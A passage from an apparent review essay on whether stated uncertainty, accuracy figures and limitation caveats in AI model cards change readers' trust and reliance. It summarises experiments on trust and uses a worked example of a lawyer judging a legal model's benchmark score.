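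Some experimental evidence supports admitting uncertainty early. Kerr and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which giving a range for a vaccine's effectiveness, rather than a single figure, had no immediate effect on trust. When participants later saw conflicting evidence, those who had first received a range lost less trust in the communicator. An AI developer that may have to correct its scores, as OpenAI did with Astra's HealthBench results, could benefit in the same way. However, Kerr and colleagues leave open what happens when the true value falls outside the stated range. That could easily happen with a benchmark, since the interval doesn't allow for mistakes in running the test.

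*Lying increases trust in science* proposes another remedy, which is to correct the public's belief that science is infallible. The paper argues that this belief is why openness about bad news lowers trust, and that better education would remove the need to hide anything. The experiments that Gretton and Mastroianni review give this idea mixed support. In one study, telling people beforehand to expect changes in health guidance protected experts' credibility. In another, trust in the health ministry still fell when a message about a hypothetical flu outbreak combined uncertainty with a reminder that knowledge of health risks is never perfect.

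Moore's most useful point for model cards is that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on "trust proxies", such as journalists, official inquiries or campaign groups, which have the time and knowledge to examine the evidence closely and interpret it. The activist group ACT UP did this for many people affected by AIDS during the epidemic. Likewise, the lawyer might never read the caveat on page 140 of a system card, but still benefit because a reviewer she trusts has read it. The experiments described here showed the uncertainty directly to ordinary readers, so they provide no evidence on whether caveats help people through trust proxies.

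### From trust ratings to decisions

All the results from van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues are ratings of how uncertain or trustworthy a number seemed. Participants did not have to use the number to estimate or decide anything.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, tested whether a confidence interval changes how likely people are to follow a numerical forecast. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first made their own forecasts, mostly of sports results, and then saw an advisor's forecast with or without a confidence interval. They could earn money for accuracy. In most of the studies, they chose between their own forecast and the advisor's. In one study, on American football, they could revise their forecasts, and Gaertig and Simmons calculated the weight they gave the advice with the same formula as in the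 lawyer's example.

The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the sports studies, people chose the advisor's forecast about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. In the football study, the interval raised the weight they gave the advice by 3 to 4 points out of 100. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was not always significant. A 95% interval worked no differently from a narrower 75% one, which fits the other signs that people pay little attention to an interval's width.

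Gaertig and Simmons offer two possible explanations. An advisor who admits uncertainty may seem more credible than one who claims to know exactly what will happen. People may also use the interval to check their own forecasts, and abandon a forecast that falls outside it. This usually helped them, because the advisor's forecasts were better than theirs. But in one baseball study, some participants received random advice and would have done better to ignore it, and the effect of the interval did not depend on the quality of the advice.

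The lawyer's own estimate of 60 lies far outside Heron's interval of 87 to 93. If the interval affected her as it affected the football forecasters, her weight of 0.8 would rise to about 0.83 or 0.84, and her estimate would rise from 84 to about 85. The justified estimate is 75, so the interval would make her calibration slightly worse. The football forecasters had a better reason to follow their interval, because it covered the result they were trying to predict, while Heron's covers only its score on similar questions.

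Stating uncertainty can also make people less willing to act on a number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports randomised trials in Norway and the US in which participants read about wearing glasses as protection against COVID-19. Seeing a margin of error made them less likely to say they would wear glasses if cases surged. They had to decide whether an uncertain benefit was worth the trouble, whereas the football forecasters had to choose whose best guess to use. The lawyer has to estimate Heron's accuracy and decide whether to buy it, so an interval might raise her estimate by a point and still make her hesitate.

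## What happens when readers are warned about the evidence behind a number

Most of the limits stated in model cards concern the evidence behind a score, such as the caveat that Heron's questions cover only English law. The closest tests of how readers respond to such caveats come from medicine and psychology.

### Two sentences added to an abstract

A systematic review gathers the studies of a treatment and assesses them together. Many doctors read only the abstract, so under a reporting guideline authors should state the limitations of the evidence there, though few do. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested whether stating them makes any difference. They took 30 published abstracts that favoured a treatment and made two versions of each, with and without a limitations section of one or two sentences.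 In one abstract, on chemotherapy for advanced urothelial cancer, the limitations were that the trials were small, none was blinded and two had closed early.

Three hundred clinicians who had published clinical trials each read one abstract, randomly assigned to be with or without a limitations section, and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6 without the section and 4.4 with it. This difference could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 0.4. Clinicians who read the section were also no less confident that the treatment could help patients.

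Yavchitz and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall of a full point, and its results make a fall that large unlikely. But a fall of 0.7 points would be a Cohen's d of about 0.3, and several of the effects described below are no larger. Also, by chance, about 67% of the clinicians who saw no limitations had training in clinical epidemiology, against 51% of those who saw them. If such training makes readers more sceptical, this imbalance may have hidden part of an effect.

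Yavchitz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The readers were experts who probably knew the usual weaknesses of systematic reviews, and their confidence was already low. The abstract stated the limitations in neutral, factual language and kept its favourable conclusion. If the first reason is right, the clinicians had already discounted the results, as Porter's physicists do, and didn't need the warning. But they would also have given the same ratings if they had skimmed past the two sentences.

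The average also covers 30 different warnings. Readers may have lowered their confidence in response to the serious ones and ignored the trivial ones, as they should, or they may have ignored them all. The trial had only five readers for each version of an abstract, which was too few to determine which happened.

### Evidence labelled "low quality"

Other researchers have given readers an overall rating of the evidence instead of a list of its flaws. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, used an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. It showed a 16% chance of infection or transmission without eye protection and a 5.5% chance with it. The original infographic, from *The Lancet*, labelled the certainty of this evidence as low.

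In the first experiment, 949 American adults saw the figures with the evidence labelled either "high" or "low". Trust in the figures averaged 4.74 out of 7 with the "high" label and 4.11 with the "low" one (d = 0.39). A second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label. Trust averaged 4.07 with "low", 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with "high". Compared with no label, only the "low" label made a significant difference (d = 0.25).

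People who saw the low label also thought eye protection was less effective, rating it 4.11 against 4.45 with no label, although everyone had seen the same two percentages. This rating is closer to a measure of weight than a trust rating is, because it reflects what people concluded from the figures. The effects on what people intended to do were weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw the low label said they were less likely to wear eye protection than people who saw the high one. In the second, the label made no significant difference to intentions.

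In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran three studies with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read an estimate of how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In the first study, the estimate was 8. Some participants also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence, often with a reason, such as a lack of data or disagreement between experts. In another version, participants read that the quality "could be high or could be low".

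The table shows the change in trust, as Cohen's d, compared with people who read nothing about the quality of the evidence. Studies that tested several wordings have a figure for each. The US figure for "high" is estimated from the published averages.

| Study | Low quality | High quality | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, second experiment | −0.25 | +0.12 | |
| UK, first study | −0.24, −0.28 | | |
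| UK, second study | | +0.24, +0.13 | −0.36 |
| UK, third study | −0.31, −0.23, −0.23 | +0.16, +0.18 | −0.22 |

Of the five increases, only the 0.24 for evidence on which experts agreed was significant. In the third UK study, which had smaller groups, only the 0.31 was significant.

Participants also rated how much they would rely on the fatality rate in their own decisions, and how much the government should. In the first study, a warning lowered these ratings by d = 0.19 or 0.20. In the second, the label "could be high or could be low" lowered them by d = 0.33. The label "high" made almost no difference.

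### What readers assume when nobody mentions quality

Schneider and colleagues concluded from the American experiments that people given no label responded as if the evidence were high quality. If so, a developer could get readers to give a score more weight by not stating its limits.

The data support a weaker version of this. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, and trust was higher with a high label than with no label in all five comparisons in the table. In the American experiment, trust among people who saw no label was about two thirds of the way from the "low" group's level to the "high" group's, and the proportion was almost the same in the third UK study. Schneider and colleagues also offer another explanation, that people assume unlabelled evidence is of middling quality but react more strongly to bad news than to good.

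On either explanation, people trusted the evidence on eye protection more when the label was left out and they didn't know the evidence was of low quality. Heron's maker could likewise expect readers to trust the score of 90 somewhat more if it published the score alone than if it also disclosed that the evidence behind it was weak.

The reaction to "could be high or could be low" supports the same conclusion. Readers learned from the sentence only that the quality of the evidence was unsettled, yet their trust fell about as far as it did for evidence that was definitely poor. Many had probably not been thinking about quality until they read the sentence. They may also have assumed that nobody adds such a remark without a reason.

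When a developer writes "we did not search the training data for these questions", some readers may treat this as an admission that the questions leaked.

In the third UK study, trust was about the same whether people read only that the quality was low or also read why. This doesn't settle whether specific caveats work better than vague ones, because people had already read the conclusion in the label. With a caveat like "All 500 questions concern leases under English law", the lawyer has to draw her own conclusion from the fact.

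A model card resembles the abstracts in Yavchitz and colleagues' trial in giving facts without a verdict, which had no detectable effect there. But most readers of a model card will have less expertise than those clinicians and may respond more like Schneider and colleagues' participants. The two sets of trials differ in both the readers and the warnings, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

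A reader's earlier opinion probably matters too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that stating uncertainty would damage trust more the more closely the evidence matched what people already believed. If so, a lawyer who expected Heron to score 90 might resent the caveats, while one who expected 60 might find them reassuring.

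### Disclosure that makes the advice worse

None of these trials shows whether readers discounted by the right amount. Research on conflicts of interest has tested this more directly, because the experimenter can know the correct answer in a laboratory task. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice less than they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest.

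They also found that disclosure can make the advice itself more biased. One reason is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate to make up for it. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels freer to exaggerate. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms in separate studies.

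With both effects at work, a reader can discount the advice and still end up worse off. Suppose Heron's maker adds its caveats and then feels free to report the best of several ways of wording the questions, which raises the score from 90 to 94. The caveats lower the weight the lawyer gives the score from 0.8 to 0.75. Her estimate was 84 before, and now it is:

60 + 0.75 × (94 − 60) = 85.5

She trusts the score less but expects more of Heron. She would have had to lower the weight to about 0.71 to keep her estimate at 84, and to about 0.44 to reach the justified estimate of 75.

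Later experiments give mixed results on how common such effects are. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* presents more evidence of perverse effects, while other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce them. Cain and Banker (2020) review the dispute in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that such results often don't carry over to real life. Cain helped make the original finding, so he isn't neutral, but the point is fair for model cards. Heron's maker probably believes in its product, and the lawyer has no clear sign of deceit to react to.

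A limits statement also differs from disclosing a conflict of interest. The lawyer already knows that the company wants to sell Heron. She learns from the caveats how well the test fits her work. Unlike an adviser, the company can't name any figure it likes, but it still chooses the heading above the result. A company that says in small print that the questions cover only English leases might be more willing to print "legal reasoning" in large letters. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers behave this way.

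Feedback and sanctions may restrain developers more than they restrain the advisers in a one-off experiment. Customers can try the model themselves, and a company that releases several models a year needs customers to believe its next score too.

### A precise average and an unpredictable lease

Even expert readers can misunderstand a limit that a developer has stated correctly. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments that presented the same scientific findings in different ways. Some graphs showed only how precisely the researchers had estimated an average. Scientists usually emphasise this uncertainty over how much individual outcomes vary, and the team found that this emphasis can cause sizable misperceptions of what a result implies, even among experts.

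The mistake is easy to make with a benchmark. Suppose Heron's 500 questions consist of ten on each of 50 leases. Its average score per lease is 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between leases. The uncertainty in the average is:

standard error = 12 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.7 points

The 95% interval is therefore 90 plus or minus 3.3, a little wider than the earlier 2.6 because questions about the same lease are related. A score of 70% on a single lease would still not be unusual. With 5,000 leases, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 points either way, but scores on individual leases would vary as much as before.

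The lawyer reviews one lease at a time. If she reads "90% ± 3.3" as a forecast for that lease, she will check Heron's work too lightly. This error is separate from overestimating Heron's average accuracy, and she could make it even if the benchmark matched her work perfectly. Heron's maker could help by also reporting how much its scores vary between leases, for example that Heron scored below 80% on 6 of the 50.

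### Does candour earn credibility?

So far, admitting limits has either lowered readers' trust in a finding or left it unchanged. O'Neill's suggestion that openness might build trust also applies to trust in the source, and psychologists have tested whether this holds for scientists who admit weaknesses in their work.

Bromme's *Fraudulent results and failed replications* describes an early experiment that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2016. They gave 91 high school students a fictitious blog post by a scientist about a drug that enhances mental performance. For some students, a comment below the post, written by either the blogger or another expert, warned that the results were less conclusive than they looked. Students rated the blogger's integrity higher when the warning came from the blogger than when it came from the other expert (r = 0.47, a large effect), and also thought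 the blogger had better intentions (r = 0.33).

These figures compare admitting a flaw with having somebody else expose it. They are good news for a company that expects outsiders to find the leaked questions anyway. But they don't show how admitting a flaw compares with staying silent, which a company would need to know if it expected nobody to look.

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, included that comparison. In their second study, participants read an interview in which a researcher discussed one of his earlier findings. He either expressed doubts about it, said that he had none and considered it definite, or did not comment on its reliability. The analysis covered 288 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 6:

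| What the researcher said about the finding | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubts | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

Expressing doubts was not significantly better than saying nothing, but denying them was clearly worse than either. An earlier study of 337 people by Altenmüller and colleagues had no condition in which the researcher said nothing, so it couldn't show whether self-criticism had raised respect for the researcher or confidence had lowered it.

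Participants rated the credibility of the researcher's future work, not of the finding he doubted. In Heron's case, that would be like asking readers how much they believe the maker's next model card, rather than how much weight they give the 90 on this one.

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) compared reactions to scientists described as arrogant or as intellectually humble, meaning aware that their knowledge may be limited or wrong. In three experiments, people trusted the humble scientist more and were more likely to believe her research. In one of them, 36% of participants who read about the humble scientist asked for information about the recommended diet, compared with 21% of those who read about the arrogant one.

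Their fifth study, with 679 participants, tested something much closer to a limits statement. It used interviews in which a psychologist discussed research on taking a break from social media. One version was neutral. In the others, the psychologist expressed personal humility (for instance by sharing credit or describing a change of mind), described the limits of the methods, or described the limits of the results.

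| Version of the interview | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

Participants believed the research less when the scientist described the limits of the methods (d ≈ 0.36) or the limits of the results (d ≈ 0.49). Their trust in the scientist did not differ significantly between the versions.

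Koetke and colleagues were looking for ways to increase trust, so they say that these two approaches "backfired". The same result is encouraging for someone who wants readers to stop overrating a number. It is close to the best outcome Heron's maker could honestly hope for, although nobody knows how much belief the research deserved.

### When a trusted source adds weight

Candour could still increase the weight of a score if readers' trust in the source rose enough. In a simple model, the score is useful to the lawyer only if the company reported it fairly and the test resembles her work. If she treats these as separate questions, then:

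weight = chance of fair reporting × chance that the test fits

Suppose that before reading any caveats, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the company reported fairly and hasn't considered whether the test might not fit. Her weight is 0.8 × 1, which gives the familiar estimate of 84. A caveat then raises her confidence in the company to 90%. What happens next depends on how serious the caveat is:

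| Caveat | Fair reporting | Test fits | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 84 |
| Minor: some questions use old-fashioned wording | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 86 |
| Serious: all questions concern another legal system | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 76 |

The minor caveat gives the score more weight. In general, a caveat adds weight if it raises trust in the company by a larger factor than it lowers confidence in the test. The break-even point here is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, so a caveat raises the lawyer's estimate if she remains more than 89% sure that the test fits.

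The effect is largest when readers start out suspicious. If the lawyer had put the chance of fair reporting at 40% and the caveat raised it to 60%, she would give the result more weight even if she then thought there was a 30% chance that the test didn't fit. The scientist in Koetke and colleagues' study had much less trust to gain, since trust was already 6.05 out of 7 in the neutral interview. This may be why only the discount appeared in their results. Readers probably trust a company selling software less to begin with, but these experiments on candour did not include one.

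If the model is right, a calculating developer would admit a small limitation to look honest and leave out any that would make the lawyer doubt the test. This would be a commercial version of Shackley and Wynne's point that authority can survive an admission of uncertainty.

The extra trust is sometimes justified. If honest companies publish caveats more often than dishonest ones, a caveat is evidence of honesty, and the lawyer should trust the company more. How much more depends on how much work the caveat took and how much worse it made the product look. Any company can copy "results may vary". Kestrel's maker would have searched its own training data and cut Kestrel's score from 85% to 83.3%, and a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to do the same.

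## How stated accuracy and stated limits change reliance on AI models

The experiments on uncertainty and caveats mostly recorded what people thought of a figure or its source. In a smaller group of studies, people used an AI model, or read its model card, after learning something about how well it worked. These studies come closer to the lawyer's situation, and several recorded what people did, though none put a caveat beside a benchmark score.

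### Following a model's predictions

This line of research began with an experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,994 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about two people, including how one had rated the other, and guessed whether the one who gave the rating wanted a second date. They then saw a model's guess and could change their own.

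Four groups each read a different figure for how often the model had been right when the researchers tested it on a large set of speed daters: 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. A fifth group read nothing about accuracy. The figures were genuine, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies. All four models gave the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so every group saw identical advice and only the accuracy information differed.

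The most useful measure is how often people switched to the model's answer when they had first disagreed with it. This is a yes-or-no version of the weight defined earlier, since people could not move partway to the model's answer. People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than the other participants. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between people in how often they switched. Offering some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

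The 90% and 95% groups clustered together, as did the 60%, 70% and no-figure groups. If readers sort models this coarsely, a caveat may have a large effect when it makes them treat a 90 as a 70, but none when it makes them treat a 95 as a 90. The lawyer's drop from 84 to 75 is between the two clusters, where the experiment had no groups.

People who saw no accuracy figure behaved like those who saw a low one. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who read nothing about the quality of the evidence trusted it more than those who read that it was poor. If both patterns hold for model cards, a developer that wants people to rely on its product should publish the accuracy figure and omit the caveats.

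The extra reliance may have been warranted. Over the first 20 dates the model was right 80% of the time, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well. Everyone else would have scored higher by copying the model every time. Yet on average, no group switched to the model's answer in more than about 60% of disagreements. A high stated accuracy therefore moved most people toward a better strategy, and a caveat that made them more cautious would probably have led to fewer correct answers.

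Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, who asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data was relevant. Readers may likewise underrate the caveat that Heron's questions all concern English law, even if they notice it, because it is about the relevance of the test.

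### After people have seen the model work

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, participants saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. The stated figure mattered much less after that:

| Share of variation that stated accuracy explained | Before the 80% | After the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
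| Trust that people reported | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Participants never learned whether any single prediction was right, so the 80% was a second score, calculated from the dates they had just judged. The lawyer would be in a similar position if a colleague told her that Heron had scored 80% on the firm's own leases.

People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate did not rely on it less after learning that it had scored 80%. In every group, final answers agreed with the model more often in the second half. Yin and colleagues think people mainly compared the model's score with their own. Someone who has just learned that she scored 60% has a reason to follow a model that scored 80%, even if she had read that it was more accurate than that. The researchers therefore suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model for it.

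In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% in the first half. When it scored 100%, people still relied more on a model with a stated accuracy of 90% than on one with 60%, but the stated accuracy made no detectable difference when it scored 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. With that wider gap, stated accuracy affected reliance even after a score of 55%.

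This is roughly how a sensible reader would behave. The lawyer started with even odds that the benchmark was a good guide (90% on her leases) or no guide (60%). Suppose she now tries Heron on 20 questions about her own leases. Bayes' rule compares how likely the result would be in each case:

| Heron's correct answers | Chance that the benchmark is a good guide | Justified estimate |
|---|---|---|
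| Before the trial | 50% | 75 |
| 16 out of 20 | 72% | 82 |
| 11 out of 20 | Less than 0.1% | 60 |

A trial score of 16 out of 20 is about 2.6 times as likely if Heron is right 90% of the time as if it is right 60% of the time, so that score raises her estimate of Heron's accuracy. If Heron scores 11 out of 20, she should ignore the benchmark.

Small trials can also mislead. Yin and colleagues warn that people may abandon an accurate model after an unlucky start. If a model gets 16 of 20 answers right (80%), the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, so its true accuracy may well be the advertised 90%.

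None of these participants read a caveat. The experiments show that a stated accuracy can change what people do, but that it has much less effect once they have a figure from their own cases. A statement of limits gives the lawyer a reason to doubt the figure of 90 but usually doesn't provide a better one.

### Showing people a weakness

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, told people about a limit. They showed 418 UK adults the output of a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person judged 15 cases, and for each case saw the photograph, the model's estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely melanoma was, a second score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best tenth of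 estimators earned a bonus.

Ventura and colleagues randomly gave participants one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples. Three others each had two example predictions, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last had one of each and also demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the model's prediction.

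The demonstration did not make people more suspicious. These are the average ratings of trust in individual predictions, from 0 to 100:

| Introduction | Trust |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the demonstrated weakness | 73 |

Only the top and bottom rows differed significantly, by about 6 points. People in the bottom row also estimated the model's accuracy about 6 points higher than people in the top row did. But those in the bottom row had seen examples as well as the weakness, so either could explain the gap.

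The last two rows are the fairer comparison because they differ only in the demonstration. Trust was 2 points higher with the demonstration, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7. A large loss of trust is therefore unlikely, but the result is consistent with a small fall, no effect or a modest rise.

A rise would fit the simple model of candour in the previous section, in which a minor caveat raises trust in the source more than it lowers trust in the evidence. People may also have felt that they understood the AI model better after a fuller introduction. Ventura and colleagues tested neither explanation.

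Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their overall trust in the system. The group that saw the weakness scored higher than the group with no examples, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for how readily people trusted AI in general. Disclosure was therefore more clearly associated with judgements of particular cases than with overall trust.

Higher trust could still match the model's actual performance more closely. Ventura and colleagues calculated the gap between people's ratings and six measures of that performance, such as the model's accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group that saw no examples and the group that was shown the weakness had significantly different gaps on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent, so it is hard to say that disclosure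 brought people's ratings closer to the model's performance.

Participants put more weight on their experience with the model than on the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the model did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and 33% for their accuracy estimates. The introduction added about 3% for both measures.

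This contrast is weaker than it looks, because calibration is calculated partly from the model's performance on each set. Suppose everyone rated every prediction at 70, and the model was right on 70% of cases in one set and 50% in another. People who saw the first set would be perfectly calibrated, and people who saw the second would be 20 points off. The set would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in quality. In the trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so they mattered about equally.

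People's trust also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. The people judging the speed daters at least received a summary score. The lawyer would learn much less about when to trust Heron by watching it produce plausible answers than by checking its answers against leases whose problems she already knows.

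The limit in this experiment was about the model, not a score. The closest equivalent on Heron's card would be a demonstration that replacing "tenant" with "lessee" can change an answer. That might make her more careful with unusually worded leases, but she wouldn't learn from it that the 90 came from questions about English law.

### Learning whether a score carries over

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave some people information much closer to that. In their experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents,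 for each correct answer, and learned after every round whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed each round, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy in earlier testing. That accuracy was about 90% for every good system and about 65% for two thirds of the bad ones. The remaining bad systems also scored about 90% in testing but did not generalise to new cases. Heron's score could mislead the lawyer in the same way.

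The value of a 90% label depended on how many bad systems were in the pool. From the true success rates, one can work out how often a participant would be right after delegating:

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking any system at random | Picking one labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people deciding alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, the labels therefore made delegating a better bet than deciding alone, which it was not without them. With nine, delegating was the worse bet even when the system was labelled 90%. The same label thus justified three very different expectations, and participants could not tell from the label which one applied.

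People used the labels to choose better systems. With three bad systems in the pool, those who saw accuracy figures earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or about 1.2 extra correct answers, than those who saw only names. With six bad systems, they earned 24 more coins. With nine, the gain was 8 coins, which could be due to chance.

The labels did not detectably change how often people delegated. Across both groups, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when the pool contained three bad systems, 48% when it contained six and 33% when it contained nine. They were right to delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but they adjusted too little. The average person would have done better to delegate nearly everything with three bad systems and nothing with nine.

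Erlei and colleagues conclude that the labels helped people less as bad systems became more common. But people used them fairly well to choose between systems. In the two worse pools, the labels cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 60% and 55%. Always choosing a system labelled 90% would have cut them by two thirds. With nine bad systems, delegating at all was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong system.

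Another 30 people were given the pool with nine bad systems and saw a second label for data quality. This label showed whether a system's accuracy would generalise, so the two labels identified the one good system in every round. When they delegated, they almost always avoided the bad systems. Per ten decisions, they earned 91 coins more than people who saw only names, while people who saw accuracy alone earned 8 coins more. The second label therefore added almost three correct answers per ten decisions.

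This is the best evidence so far that people can act on information about whether a score carries over to their own cases. But the information made them rely on AI more. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, compared with about a third for other people facing the same pool. They used the label to identify which 90% figure to believe, whereas a caveat usually gives readers a reason to doubt one. Heron's maker could include a similarly reassuring statement if it had a true one, for example that the questions came from 200 recent leases like those a small commercial firm handles.

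Even these participants relied on AI too little. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they made over 40% of the decisions themselves. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had always delegated, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but did not test these explanations.

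A model card is harder to interpret than the labels Erlei and colleagues tested. The researchers explained both labels in a tutorial, and only people who then answered every comprehension question correctly could continue. The data-quality label was simply "high" or "low", and it was always right. The lawyer, by contrast, has to work out for herself what a test on English leases implies for her practice. The researchers tested the second label only in the worst pool, so it is unclear how much it would help where most systems are good.

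### Model cards in use

One trial has tested whole model cards, but it measured the models' popularity. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and added detailed cards averaging about 600 words. They posted 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the week after. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

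In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang et al. suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches. Chance is another possible explanation, since each batch was small. In the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang et al. moved the experiment to the supplementary material and dropped it from the abstract.

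Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about the effect of limits statements. The new cards also described what each model did and how to use it, and either could attract downloads. And a good limits statement should drive some people away. If Heron's card convinced lawyers in Texas to look elsewhere, downloads would fall even though the card had worked as intended.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics, and then 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work without formal training in the field. Both groups thought aloud as they explored a card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

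After exploring the model's standard card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Some thought it sorted text in general, and one mistook the dataset for the model. These readers could hardly have judged whether a test suited their purpose, even if its caveats were good. The confusion arose partly because the explanation was spread over two cards, one for the model and one for the older model it was based on.

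One expert first thought that the model performed well on a subgroup of the data, but changed their mind after seeing how few examples the subgroup contained. Statements of limits are supposed to have this effect, though this is a single case. The limit here was a plain number in the same table as the score, and another expert warned that readers might not pay attention to that number.

Vaguer warnings worked less well. One expert called such ethics statements a "cop-out" because they only say there is some bias somewhere. One analyst thought "bias" was a technical term for how a model fits its data, unrelated to discrimination. Another asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended.

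Some readers discounted scores without prompting. One analyst said that when a card reported only one metric, they suspected the developer had picked the one that looked good. A caveat may add little for a reader like this.

One analyst would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if finding the right information took much effort. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, the analyst could read 120 to 160 words in that time. Liang and colleagues found that model cards on Hugging Face averaged 191 words, so the analyst could read most of a card that length. But cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, and system cards are far longer.

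Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card that let readers test the model on their own sentences and warned them when a subgroup was small. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand, and one liked not having to take the developer's word for how well the model worked. Two others worried that too much guidance on ethics and safety would create a false sense of security. The interviews didn't measure whether the analysts' estimates of the model's accuracy improved.

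Interactive cards did less well in a survey in Hugging Face's *User Studies*. Most respondents were overwhelmed by one from Nazneen Rajani, a co-author of the interview study. The survey lists eight respondents, including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager.

Respondents to a Hugging Face survey ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they would look at first. Their rankings closely followed the order in which the question listed the sections, so they may not reflect the respondents' actual preferences. When asked what they most needed to know about a model, their priorities included its task, training data, instructions, limitations and licence, but not its evaluation results.

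### What nobody has tested

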